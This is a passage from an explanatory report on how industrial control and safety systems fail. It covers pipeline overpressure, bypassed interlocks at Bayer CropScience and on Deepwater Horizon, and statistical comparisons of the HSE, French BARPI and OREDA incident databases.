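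The control failure still determined when the pipe broke. The NTSB found that a proper contingency plan could have reduced or avoided the pressure rise, and the pipe would then probably have survived that evening. But the flaw was growing, so even with the power supply fixed, a later pressure increase within the permitted range might have burst the pipe under a residential street.

Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, said the weld was perhaps the technical reason for the explosion but called the explosion "an organizational accident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*. His presentation that November, Sumwalt (2011), also included the finding that critical components at Milpitas were vulnerable to single-point failures. One electrical fault had been enough to defeat the normal controls there, although the mechanical backup limited the pressure.

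### Protection that no single error can defeat

After the Merrimack Valley accident, NTSB asked PHMSA to require protection for low-pressure networks that "cannot be defeated by a single operator error or equipment failure". It also asked PHMSA to alert gas companies to the danger and urge them to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. NTSB believed such an analysis would have revealed the problem with the sensing lines.

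Several devices could provide the protection:

- **A relief valve** lets gas escape safely into the air when the pressure is too high.
- **A slam-shut valve** closes completely at a set pressure. It is a form of trip.
- **A regulator at each home** protects the appliances even if the pressure in the main is too high.

The first two would help only if they sensed the pressure in a pipe that was still in use. A slam-shut valve connected to the abandoned main in Lawrence would have stayed open. A regulator at each home avoids this problem, because a mistake at one station cannot disable thousands of home regulators at once. Columbia Gas rebuilt the Merrimack Valley network this way, with higher pressure in the mains and a regulator and an automatic flow-limiting valve for each customer.

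By May 2019, NiSource had located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs. It was also installing automatic pressure-control equipment and remote monitoring on all its low-pressure networks, which numbered 732 at the time of the accident.

National rules have taken much longer. Congress ordered changes in the PIPES Act of 2020, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2023) proposed regulations in response to Congress and NTSB. Under the proposal, any station that serves a low-pressure network would need a second form of overpressure protection and remote pressure monitoring if a company builds, replaces, moves or otherwise changes the station, according to the trade article *The Distribution Rule Advances* from EnergyWorldNet. PHMSA's advisory committee found the proposal technically feasible and supported its main elements, but wanted the agency to follow Congress's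 requirements more closely.

The rule was still unfinished in September 2026, when ITS Training, a company serving the industry, advised operators to start ranking their stations by how much work they needed. Gas companies had objected to a one-year deadline for evaluating existing stations and to a process that would let work go ahead only if PHMSA raised no objection. Eight years after the accident, NTSB's main recommendation on overpressure protection had not become a national requirement, although individual companies had acted on it.

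EnergyWorldNet reports that PHMSA is considering letting companies use the same method of protection twice, giving them much more time to upgrade existing stations, and accepting either remote monitoring or a mechanical pressure device on existing low-pressure lines. Two devices of the same type can protect a network well if they sense pressure in different places. If the final rule does not require that, a company could add another regulator that senses the same main, and a crew cutting off that main could still disable all the regulators. Remote monitoring by itself would not close a valve. Columbia Gas already had it in 2018, and the alarms in Columbus came seven minutes after the pressure began to rise.

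## Bypassed and inhibited protection: Bayer CropScience 2008 and Deepwater Horizon 2010

In some accidents, people at the site had switched off a safeguard themselves, often for good reasons. Engineers call this a bypass, an inhibit or an override. At the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008, operators were able to fill a vessel because two interlocks had been bypassed, and the resulting explosion killed two workers. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, where explosions killed 11 people on 20 April 2010, the crew had silenced some gas alarms and disabled an automatic shutdown. The bypasses were decisive at Bayer, but their effect on the rig is much less certain.

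### Why people switch safeguards off

Some plants cannot start without a bypass. For example, a trip may stop a pump when the pressure in its outlet pipe is very low, because that could mean the pipe has burst. The pressure is zero before the pump starts, so the operator has to bypass the trip until the pressure builds up. Technicians also use bypasses to test or repair a device without shutting down the plant.

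Nuisance trips are a weaker reason for bypassing a safety device. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates US offshore oil and gas, found that some operators kept devices bypassed for long periods, including emergency shutdown devices at boat landings, because waves and weather kept setting them off (BSEE, 2025). Production pressure adds to the temptation, since a false trip during a start-up can waste hours of work.

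### What a bypass adds to the risk

A trip fails to act if it is broken or if someone has bypassed it. When both chances are small, they can simply be added:

chance of failure on demand ≈ chance that the trip is broken + fraction of the time it is bypassed

The high-level switch on the example tank had a 0.01 chance of being broken when needed. If the staff bypass it for 2% of the year, or about a week, the chance that it won't work when needed rises to 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Buying a switch that breaks half as often would only reduce this to 0.025.

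The sum assumes that an emergency is equally likely at any time. But bypasses are common during start-ups, when levels and temperatures are changing and operators do more by hand. If the bypassed week is also the most dangerous week, the result depends on how many of the emergencies occur in it:

chance of failure on demand = share of emergencies during the bypass + remaining share × 0.01

| Share of emergencies that occur in the bypassed week | Chance that the trip fails to act |
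|---|---|
| 2% (spread evenly over the year) | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.51 |

Having an operator watch the tank during the bypass removes most of the extra risk. If the operator fails to stop the pump one time in ten, the rate HSE typically assumes for a response to an alarm, the figure in the top row falls to about 0.012 and the figure in the bottom row to 0.055. But the operator needs a reliable reading and enough time to act, and the crew at Bayer had neither.

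### Bayer: a vessel that had to be hot before it was filled

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) is the official account. The unit made methomyl, a chemical used to produce the pesticide Larvin. Centrifuges separated most of the methomyl from the solvents as crystals. Some stayed in the waste liquid, and the plant destroyed this methomyl in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater so that it could burn the liquid as boiler fuel.

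Methomyl breaks down when hot, releasing heat and gas. Operators were supposed to fill about 30% of the treater with clean solvent and heat it to 135°C before letting in any waste. The incoming methomyl would then break down almost at once, so little would be present at any time. In a cool vessel it would accumulate. If the mixture then warmed up, the heat from the breakdown would speed up the reaction, which would release still more heat.

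Interlocks held the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough and liquid was circulating through its heater and cooler. But more than one operator said the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock during start-ups, opened the valve 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature and let the reaction supply the remaining heat.

Bypassing the interlock had worked before, but it removed the check at every temperature when the operators needed only a few degrees of leeway. Bayer could have repaired the heater or, after a safety review, lowered the interlock's setting slightly. Even a setting of 120°C would have kept the valve shut while the vessel was cold.

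### A restart with unfinished controls

During the summer of 2008, Bayer replaced the treater and installed a new Siemens control system. Operators had received formal training on the same type of system for the neighbouring Larvin unit, and managers assumed this was enough. But making methomyl involved more difficult chemistry, and the new screens used some different units, such as showing a level as a total quantity instead of a percentage. Operators attached paper conversion sheets to the console, but some sheets were not ready. One operator said "we were pretty much guessing" about the solvent proportions.

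The old system let operators change several values at once, but the new one accepted only one change at a time. Some equipment required at least three screens, and the overview screens operators had requested were not available. Operators were also working from an unapproved draft procedure, over 1,000 pages long, that did not explain how to use the new controls.

The crew restarted the unit before engineers had checked all the controls and instruments. A valve was missing from one solvent line and another valve was broken, which upset the solvent proportions and kept the methomyl from crystallising. It stayed dissolved and flowed towards the treater, but operators who opened a centrifuge and found no crystals concluded that the unit was not making methomyl. The methomyl concentration in the waste reached as much as 40%, nearly twice the usual 22%. Four laboratory samples taken over two days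 had shown unusually high levels upstream, but nobody acted on them.

| Time on 28 August | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:00 a.m. | An operator opens the feed valve by hand, although the treater is nearly empty and unheated |
| 6:14 p.m. | The crew starts the circulation pump. The vessel is about 30% full, at 60 to 65°C |
| 6:38 p.m. | The temperature starts to climb steadily |
| 10:21 p.m. | Circulation stops, and within three minutes the temperature reaches 141°C |
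| About 10:25 p.m. | A high-pressure alarm sounds. The control-room operator suspects a blocked vent and sends two colleagues to check it |
| 10:33 p.m. | The treater explodes |

The rising temperature did not worry the control-room operator, because it looked like a normal start-up. The stored data showed steam flowing to the heater, but investigators found the steam valve closed. The heat came from the methomyl and a related chemical breaking down. Circulation stopped because an error in the new control program closed the valves to both the heater and the cooler. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the loss of circulation made no difference, since full cooling could not have stopped the reaction by then.

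Either interlock would have kept the waste out that morning, because the vessel was far too cold and the circulation pump did not start until 14 hours after the feed. But the operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the flow interlock bypassed. Supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could override safeguards that interfered with a start-up, which defeated the password protection.

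The explosion killed both operators who had gone to check the vent, one of them 41 days later. Authorities advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors for about three hours. Debris hit the shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but the tank survived. The unit's monitors for that chemical were out of order, but Bayer's emergency staff did not know this and relied on them to detect a leak.

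### How much the bypasses mattered at Bayer

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board did not name the bypasses in its list of five causes, which begins with inadequate checks before the restart and poor training on the new controls. But elsewhere it found that bypassing the interlocks "directly resulted in the runaway reaction". The second judgment is more convincing. The operating procedure warned that a mixture with more than 1.3% methomyl could run away when heated, and even the usual 22% waste would have been far above that limit in a vessel without clean solvent. Upstream mistakes made the mixture stronger, but putting it into a cold, empty vessel would have been dangerous even without them.

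No other protection could compensate for the missing interlocks. The relief system could handle a fire around the vessel only if the contents were less than 2% methomyl, and investigators estimated that they were at least 40% methomyl. The original designers had concluded that no relief system could prevent the vessel from failing if the concentration exceeded the design limit.

Bayer's 2005 hazard review team relied on the interlocks being active. The team noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but recommended nothing to prevent this. After an explosion killed a worker in the same unit in 1993, investigators had told the plant's previous owner to revise its procedure for bypassing interlocks during start-ups. After the 2008 accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked Bayer to examine in its hazard reviews what would happen if someone deliberately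 disabled a safeguard.

### Deepwater Horizon: an alarm that would not wake the crew

Transocean's rig Deepwater Horizon was working on BP's Macondo well, about 40 miles off Louisiana, when oil and gas surged up to the rig. The gas ignited, and the rig sank two days later. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how the rig's alarms worked.

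According to the National Academies, Deepwater Horizon had 27 combustible gas detectors, 13 of which could trigger automatic responses such as shutting down ventilation fans. The detectors at the engine-room air intakes only raised an alarm on the bridge. Someone there had to decide whether to stop the engines, which could ignite gas, and whether to sound the general alarm.

Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that the general alarm was "inhibited". According to Claims Journal (2010), he said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. PBS's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* reported that the system had been inhibited for a year. Williams thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010).

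Accounts differ on how much the crew had switched off. The U.S. Coast Guard found that some detectors still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. The maritime news site gCaptain argued in its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* that the setting only kept a detector from triggering the general alarm, and that the bridge still received the warning. The bridge received several gas alarms on the night of the accident, so at least part of the system was working as gCaptain described.

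Transocean denied that the setting was an oversight or a convenience. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig Worker*, it said that bridge staff monitored hundreds of individual alarms and that a person controlled the general alarm. The company later said that the Coast Guard prohibited systems in which a detector sounds the general alarm automatically. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*, it argued that repeated false alarms cause injuries and teach people to ignore the real one. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, Transocean also released part of an April 2010 inspection report that found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited except those being serviced.

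The argument about false alarms is sound, as the pipeline control rooms showed. The inspection is weaker evidence, because all the detectors can work while their link to the general alarm is off. An audit for BP seven months earlier had also found two gas detectors and seven fire detection devices out of order. A panel in the drillers' cabin was showing faults and an override that disabled the fire and gas system there, and the drillers on duty did not know.

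People who are relied on to act in an emergency also need instructions. The officer on Deepwater Horizon's bridge knew of several gas alarms but did not stop the engines, because nobody had trained her to do so and she knew of no procedure that required it. The rig's procedures required the crew to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors had activated, but the crew did not do so.

### The shutdown that the crew had disabled

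The crew had also bypassed a protection on the control panel for the blowout preventer, the seabed equipment meant to seal the well. Air pressure inside the panel's enclosure kept gas away from the electrical parts. If the pressure dropped, for example because someone opened the panel's doors, the power was supposed to cut out automatically to prevent sparks.

Williams testified that a supervisor, Mark Hay, rebuked him for restoring an automatic function that the crew had bypassed. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), Williams recalled Hay saying that the crew had kept the function off for five years and that "the entire fleet" did the same. The crew had a practical reason to dislike this shutdown, because an open door could cut power to the panel that the drillers would need to control the well in an emergency, and someone then had to clear and restart it.

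### How much difference would the rig's alarms have made?

An earlier general alarm would have helped some people more than others. Four of the dead were last seen on the drill floor and one on the crane deck, where mud and gas were visibly erupting. The other six were in the mud pump room and the shaker house, where the crew processed drilling mud. If they did not already know about the blowout, a warning could have given them time to leave, but only a little, because the first explosion came immediately after the drill floor telephoned the bridge.

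The U.S. Coast Guard judged that stopping the engines as soon as the alarms appeared might have avoided or delayed the explosions near the engine rooms. It would not have removed the ignition sources on the drill floor, where the first explosion occurred. The engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well, so without engine power the rig could have drifted and damaged the pipe connecting it to the seabed. MarineLink reported that Transocean's own investigation concluded the gas was bound to ignite, although the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

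The Coast Guard's investigators never established what ignited the gas, so they could not say whether the bypassed shutdown on the control panel mattered. Vice-Admiral Brian Salerno of the Coast Guard told Congress that the loss of well control triggered the disaster and that bypassed alarms and shutdowns, along with poor maintenance and training, may have made it worse, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told*.

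### Are bypasses a warning sign?

A bypassed safeguard found after an accident can count as a missed warning only if such bypasses are less common at plants that do not have accidents. If Hay was right about the fleet, every other Transocean rig had the same bypass and did not explode. The bypass may have made all the rigs more dangerous, but no one could have used it to tell which one was about to have an accident.

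Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident in a given year, and inspectors find improper bypasses at 90% of the plants that are about to have one. What a bypass tells them depends on the other plants:

| Share of other plants with improper bypasses | Chance of an accident at a plant with one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 667 |
| 10% | 1 in 112 |

Figures on how often safeguards are bypassed are hard to find. BSEE's 2025 inspections covered five offshore production platforms, each with a different operator, and found poor control of bypasses at several of them. One had been producing with its entire safety system bypassed by mistake. Staff were not recording bypasses properly, and at several facilities the software that stores alarms and operators' actions was not working. These findings came from inspections rather than accident investigations, so they show that serious lapses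 can exist without a disaster. But the five platforms were a small sample chosen for their risk, and BSEE did not calculate how much of the time their safeguards were out of service.

Earlier cases also suggest that disabled or faulty safeguards are common. Many users of the Buncefield switch had left off its padlock, and BP had run the Texas City tower for years with an unreadable sight glass. Some evidence from Britain's offshore industry points the other way. Small leaks often come from corrosion or poor mechanical design, while larger releases tend to involve lapses such as weak control of overrides, according to an article in Offshore Engineer (2018). However, that comparison leaves out installations that had no releases.

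A bypass alone is therefore a poor predictor of an accident. It is much more worrying under any of three conditions, all of which were present at Bayer: nobody is monitoring the process in place of the bypassed protection, the people on shift don't know about the bypass, and no other layer could stop the accident.

### How companies authorise and track bypasses

US offshore rules allow companies to bypass a safety device only while it is temporarily out of service for start-up, maintenance or testing, and require them to bypass as few devices as possible. In an earlier alert, *Improperly Bypassed Safety Devices Poses Work and Environmental Hazards*, BSEE also told companies to monitor bypassed devices, flag them clearly and regularly check for forgotten ones.

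The 2025 inspections found that some companies interpreted these rules loosely. Several allowed bypasses for "repair" and "troubleshooting", and their procedures did not define "maintenance" well. One allowed a bypass to last 12 hours after only a conversation between the control-room operator and the platform's manager. Some control systems had a selector that bypassed a whole group of devices, with no list of which ones needed to be bypassed for a particular job.

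Even a permitted bypass can disable too much protection. One pressure sensor often serves both a low-pressure trip and a high-pressure trip. Pressure is naturally low during a start-up, so the operator needs to bypass only the low-pressure trip. But BSEE found that operators commonly used a "maintenance bypass", which ignores everything the sensor sends, including a fault signal, and so also disables the high-pressure trip while the pressure is rising.

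The agency wants companies to log each bypassed device, the reason for the bypass, and when it began and ended, and to show every active bypass on control-room screens. A company can also program a start-up bypass to end automatically, for example once the pressure rises above the low-pressure limit. Several of the companies required bypass audits in their written procedures, but gave the inspectors none for the platforms in question.

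A bypass made in the control program may not appear in a log. On the platform with no working safety system, a project team had bypassed groups of devices in the program during construction, while production was stopped, so that they would not interfere with the work. Nobody removed the bypasses before production resumed. BSEE recommends that companies record such changes and confirm that they are reversed before the project ends.

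## What collections of control-system incidents show

A report on a single accident can explain how a gauge stuck or why a crew bypassed an interlock, but not how often such problems cause accidents, because investigators mostly choose cases for their severity. To find out how often they do, researchers have to gather many incidents and sort them by cause, as the NTSB did on a small scale with 13 pipeline accidents.

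HSE, the French environment ministry and a group of oil companies have made broader collections. Their results appear to disagree, in large part because each counted different things. HSE traced the largest share of its incidents to poor specifications. The French ministry found that when the controlling part of a system failed, the direct cause was usually an error in the control room. In the oil companies' data, nearly all the failures are in sensors and valves.

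### HSE's 34 incidents

HSE began logging control-system incidents in the late 1980s, after finding that its older records often lacked the detail needed to spot trends. *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, a paper by Jones, an HSE official, summarises the first fifty or so reports, which covered only a few months. About half the incidents involved software problems, a third involved the operator interface, and a third involved maintenance work, such as attempts to defeat interlocks. Only a tenth came from faulty computer hardware. The shares exceed 100% because an incident could have several causes. Jones also wrote that a "remarkable number" of companies did not adequately understand the systems they were using.

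A fuller analysis followed in 1995. Its second edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), revises the references but keeps the same incidents. It describes 12 incidents at length and summarises another 22, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). The incidents come from many kinds of workplace and include fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases, an acid spill and a drilling rig that listed.

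HSE classified each incident by the phase of the system's life in which the main mistake occurred. The examples in this table are invented and apply to the fuel tank described at the start.

| Phase | Share of incidents | Number | What such a mistake might look like on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 | Nobody asks for a trip to stop the pump |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | The company fits a faster pump but leaves the alarm level as it was |
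| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | The trip shares a sensor with the control loop |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | The float corrodes and nobody tests it |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | An electrician wires the switch to the wrong pump |

A specification has to state what the system must do and how reliably. For the tank, it might require a switch that stops the pump at 9.5 metres and fails no more than once in 100 demands. If the specified level is wrong, even a switch that never fails will stop the pump at the wrong point. If the failure limit is missing, the company may buy a switch that fails too often, and nothing in the paperwork will show that it is unsuitable.

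HSE warns that the sample is small and that the percentages have little statistical significance. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The categories "changes after commissioning" and "operation and maintenance" differ by only two incidents.

The incidents were probably not a random sample. The booklet's main purpose is to raise awareness, using case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented. Incidents with obscure or unavoidable causes would have been less useful for that, so the booklet is weak evidence of how many failures are preventable.

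Assigning an incident to a single phase also involves judgment. For example, the missing trip at Texas City was a gap in the specification, but poor maintenance also contributed. Jones counted an inadequate specification as a software problem, so his "half" and HSE's 44% may partly reflect the same kind of mistake under different names.

### A computer that froze its outputs at the wrong moment

In one of HSE's incidents, a computer controlling a process detected a fault and held all its outputs where they were, at a moment when one of them needed to change. HSE does not name the plant, but its comments closely match an incident in IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter that the chemical company ICI issued in October 1981. The two may be the same event.

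In the newsletter's case, the computer ran a batch reactor, a vessel that makes one load of product at a time. Its programmers had told it to respond to any plant fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every valve as it was. One day the following happened:

1. The reactor received its catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction.
2. The computer began to increase the flow of cooling water to the condenser, which removed the reaction's heat.
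3. A sensor signalled that the oil in a gearbox was low.
4. The computer sounded the alarm and froze its outputs, so the cooling water stayed at a low flow.
5. The operators went to check the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal.
6. By then the reactor had overheated. Its relief valve opened and discharged the contents into the air.

A sensor fault caused the false oil signal, but a real signal would have had the same effect. The computer worked as programmed. The mistake was in the instruction, which was based on the assumption that a plant is safest if nothing changes. That is often true when temperatures and flows are steady, but a reaction that has just started will keep producing more heat, whatever the valve positions.

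The designers had studied what would happen if flows, temperatures and pressures went wrong, but they treated the computer as a "black box" and did not ask what it would do in each situation. The newsletter advised asking this separately for every kind of fault and every stage of the batch, and it criticised blanket rules such as "When a fault develops, do this".

A blanket rule of holding valves in position would be no better. Doing so would have prevented the rise in pressure at San Bruno, but it caused the overheating at the reactor.

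### A shield door and three separate changes

Another incident in HSE's collection involved a thick door that shielded people from radiation. An interlock should have kept the door closed whenever opening it was dangerous, but three separate changes to the system had disabled the interlock.

HSE's account is anonymised, but the case resembles one at the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England. Wilkie (1993), in *BNFL fined over safety breach at Sellafield*, reported that on 15 September 1991 workers moved a container of highly radioactive waste into a cell for monitoring while both of the cell's shield doors were open. An interlock should have allowed only one to open at a time. Nobody had closed the doors after maintenance, and anyone standing near them could have received a high radiation dose. An operator noticed the problem on a television monitor, and nobody was hurt.

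Several changes that each look harmless can together defeat an interlock. Suppose a door has three protections: a check in the control program, a separate wired switch and a radiation detector that keeps the door shut. A programmer removes the check to make maintenance easier, knowing that the switch and the detector remain. An electrician later bypasses the switch because it sticks, believing that the program and the detector still protect the door. Someone else then turns down the detector because it gives false alarms, thinking that the program and the switch still work. The door now has no working protection.

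Taum Sauk's backup probes had a similar history. To catch this kind of problem, a reviewer has to check each change against the system as it stands after all the earlier changes, not against the original drawings.

British Nuclear Fuels, which ran Sellafield, had the same problem again within months. In April 1992 it discovered that someone had overridden the interlock on a shield door in another building. Inspectors had decided not to prosecute over the first incident because they hoped the company would correct the weakness. After the second incident, magistrates fined the company £6,000.

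### The French accident database

BARPI, an office of the French environment ministry, has studied a much larger set of cases. It keeps a national database of industrial accidents, ARIA, and has used it for three studies. The studies divide an automated system into the sensors, the "processing function" that determines the response, and the actuators.

The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* covers sensors in Part 1/3 (2012) and processing in Part 2/3 (2014). BARPI's *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels Partie 3/3* (2020) covers actuators.

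| | Sensors | Processing | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents up to the end of | 2011 | 2012 | 2018 |
| Cases analysed | 345, in four industries | 325 | 326 |
| Cases in which the equipment was missing or insufficient | 43% | 15% | No separate figure |
| Direct causes of the failures | Not classified in the same way | 63% monitoring errors, 37% component failures | 67% equipment faults, 20% outside events, 13% human actions |

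For each study, researchers searched the database for keywords and then read the accident summaries. They included an accident if the equipment caused it, made it worse, or could have helped but was absent.

### When the sensor was not there

In about 150 of the 345 sensor accidents, the problem was that no suitable sensor had been installed. This is easy to overlook in reliability work, which focuses on failures of installed equipment.

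The figure should be read with some care because the category is broad. It includes a fire at a shrimp-processing plant in January 2010 that killed a firefighter. The fire started in a room that held polystyrene boxes and had no smoke detector. Missing safety devices such as fire and gas detectors account for 70% of the accidents blamed on an absent sensor in food processing, and 85% in metalworking. These devices would have limited many of the accidents, but they had nothing to do with how the plant was controlled.

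The rule for counting a sensor as absent can also produce both undercounts and overcounts. The accident analysis had to mention the absence, and the company had to plan to install a sensor afterwards, so a company that learned nothing from its accident would be left out. The rule can also include accidents that a sensor would not have prevented, because almost any accident looks as if one more sensor would have prevented it, and the new device might have been broken or ignored on the day.

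Level sensors were the main exception. They had more often failed than been missing, especially in refineries, where failed position and level sensors accounted for 39% of the sensor accidents and missing ones for 8%. The ministry suggests this is because industry long preferred mechanical level gauges, which wear, clog and jam. The stuck gauge at Buncefield and the jammed level switch at Texas City fit that explanation.

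In January 2009, a French refinery overfilled a petrol tank, as had happened on a larger scale at Buncefield. The tank's gauge was reading more than 4 metres too low, and staff had known of the fault for eight days. When a separate high-level alarm went off at 2:23 p.m., they kept filling the tank, although the procedure required them to stop the pumps. At 4:45 p.m. the gauge reading stopped rising, and the control system sent a message that the level was steady when the tank was supposed to be filling. A technician went to look and found petrol spilling out. Only about 10 cubic metres escaped, compared with more than 250 at Buncefield, where nobody had set up the same kind of check correctly.

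### How many "monitoring errors" were the operator's?

The second study defines the processing function broadly, to include the computer, its program, wiring and screens, and the people in the control room. Some part of this function failed in 275 of the 325 cases, and the ministry classed 173 of these failures, or 63%, as monitoring errors. In most of the monitoring errors, the operator reacted late or not at all.

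About half of the monitoring errors were errors of perception, meaning that the operator did not notice something. Nearly 80% of those cannot be put down to carelessness, because the necessary information was not available. An instrument or display had failed, or the designers had never planned to show the reading.

In one accident in this group, at a chemical plant in March 2005, a badly calibrated pressure sensor made a valve close, and 0.6 tonnes of hydrogen chloride escaped from the furnaces in ten minutes. The pressure reading had no alarm, and the system did not compare it with a second sensor that measured the same thing. Control room staff did not detect the problem, and a person living next to the plant raised the alarm.

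If half of the 173 errors were errors of perception, and 80% of those were due to missing information, about 69 cases belong more naturally with the equipment and its design. Moving them changes the result completely:

| | Ministry's classification | With missing information counted as an equipment or design problem |
|---|---|---|
| People in the control room | 173 (63%) | About 104 (38%) |
| Equipment and design | 102 (37%) | About 171 (62%) |

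The ministry would probably not object, since it says that most perception errors cannot be directly attributed to the operator. But a reader who remembers only the 63% figure would draw the wrong conclusion. Malone and colleagues made the same complaint about Three Mile Island.

Misinterpreted information accounted for over a quarter of the monitoring errors. In May 2011, cold weather was causing newly installed level sensors at a refinery to give false high-level alarms. A worker had closed the wrong valve during a transfer, and fuel oil was flowing into a tank that was already full. The operator did not recognise the real alarm among the false ones. A worker on his rounds found the tank overflowing, and 1,000 cubic metres of oil spilled into the basin around it.

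Decision errors were less common. Most involved distrust of the automatic system, but some involved too much trust in it. In July 2009, a power station operator overrode two high-level alarms and spilled 22 cubic metres of fuel oil. Telling operators to trust the system more would have helped there, but it would have made the error worse at a chemical site in January 2007. Operators at that site ignored repeated pressure alarms because a scale showed 132 tonnes in a tank that could hold 150. The scale had drifted, and 800 kilograms of a corrosive chemical escaped.

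Some incidents happened while the operator was elsewhere. In February 1999, a worker who should have been watching a tank of molten sodium was busy in another unit and did not hear the alarm. The sodium overflowed through a vent and exploded when it touched snow. The French Ministry of Ecology cites a 2002 HSE survey of 107 automated British sites, which found that 37% of control rooms were not permanently staffed. In 90% of the others, the operator was often away doing something else.

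### Design in the two collections

The ministry identified 314 root causes for the 275 processing failures, because some accidents had more than one. Specification and design accounted for 45% of the root causes, including programming (20% of the total) and the design of hardware and screens. Problems in day-to-day operation, such as poor training, work organisation and maintenance, accounted for another 46%.

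The 45% is close to HSE's 44% but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures measure different things. HSE's 44% covers only specification. Adding its 15% for design and implementation gives 59%, which is the closer equivalent. HSE's figure is also a share of incidents, while the French one is a share of causes. The 45% represents about 141 causes, so at most 51% of the 275 accidents had a cause of this kind, and fewer if some had more than one.

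Both collections still support the more modest claim that many control systems caused accidents while working as designed. One example, similar to San Bruno, occurred at a French chemical plant in April 2006. Technicians disconnected a faulty pressure sensor for maintenance, but nobody had specified what the control system should do while the sensor was disconnected. The system responded to the missing signal by opening a steam valve, and a heater went from 24°C to 120°C in half an hour. Sulphur dichloride leaked out and reacted with moisture to form a cloud of hydrogen chloride.

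### Valves and pumps

The third study found more equipment faults than the second, mainly because it did not count people as part of the equipment. Valves were involved in 36% of the cases and pumps in 12%. BARPI knew or suspected the first cause in 287 of the 326 accidents, and in 67% of those it was an equipment fault. The records did not show exactly what had gone wrong in about half of the equipment faults.

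A fire at a petrochemical plant in December 2012 shows that an accident can follow a successful trip if an actuator fails. During a five-yearly maintenance shutdown, someone had apparently left a heavy wrench inside a gas compressor. Ten days after the restart, the wrench struck the moving parts and made the compressor shake violently. The vibration trip shut it down, as intended, but two valves then failed to isolate it. The non-return valve was dirty, and the motorised valve had not closed fully, partly because the shutdown had cut the power to its motor. Gas leaked into the oil, which caught fire, and the plant burned off its gas for 24 hours, producing thick black smoke.

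In 1996, another valve did the opposite of what the control program commanded because someone had swapped the two air hoses that operated it. The resulting explosion killed one person. BARPI also lists valves whose signal showed them as closed when they were open, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

Choosing what a valve does when it loses power or its signal is also difficult. According to BARPI, a valve meant to contain a leak should close, and one meant to drain a vessel should open. Some of the accidents happened because designers had chosen the wrong position.

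BARPI traced these direct causes to poor design or choice of equipment in 43% of cases, poor organisation of inspection and maintenance in 45%, and poor procedures or training in 45%. One accident could have several of these causes. Better valves would therefore have prevented only some of the accidents in which a valve failed.

### Component failures and accident causes

The oil companies' figures come from OREDA, a database of equipment failures. According to the French Ministry of Ecology, 42% of the failures in automatic control and safety systems at the facilities of ten international oil groups between 1981 and 2009 were in sensors, 50% in actuators and 8% in the logic that connects them. HSE's and the ministry's results suggest that many accidents start with how people specified the logic, so an engineer who relied only on the OREDA figures would put too little effort into checking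 it.

The two kinds of data answer different questions. A reliability database counts broken devices, whether or not anyone was hurt. An accident database counts accidents, whether or not anything was broken. Two earlier cases show how far apart the counts can be:

- **Buncefield.** A complete reliability database would record all 14 times the tank gauge stuck, while an accident database would record one accident.
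- **Merrimack Valley.** A reliability database would record no failure at the station, because both regulators worked as designed.

The French cases allow a rough comparison with OREDA. Before narrowing the sensor study to four industries, the ministry had found 640 sensor accidents. The second row of this table compares these 640 with all the cases in the other two studies. The third row includes only accidents in which a component failed, assuming that they make up 57% of the 640, the same share as in the four industries.

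| | Sensors | Processing or logic | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OREDA, component failures | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| French studies, all accidents | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| French studies, accidents with a failed component | 55% | 16% | 29% |

Leaving out missing equipment and human errors lowers the share for processing from 25% to 16%, so the definition accounts for a good part, but not all, of the difference from OREDA. The comparison is crude because the studies cover different years, some accidents appear in more than one study, and French factories use different equipment from oil installations.

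OREDA's 8% is also weak evidence that logic units are reliable. The data came from 987 models of sensor and 907 models of valve, but only 10 models of logic unit. A plant has far fewer logic units than sensors, so logic units would account for few of the failures even if each one failed as often as a sensor. A logic unit may also handle signals from many sensors and valves, so a single failure can matter more.

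The distinction affects the calculations that companies use to justify their safeguards. The high-level switch on the example tank had a 0.01 chance of being broken when needed, based on how often such switches wear out. Suppose one switch in 20 also has a specification or installation mistake that stops it from ever working on its tank. The average chance of failure across all the tanks would then be about 0.06 (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01).

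### Start-ups, shutdowns and repairs

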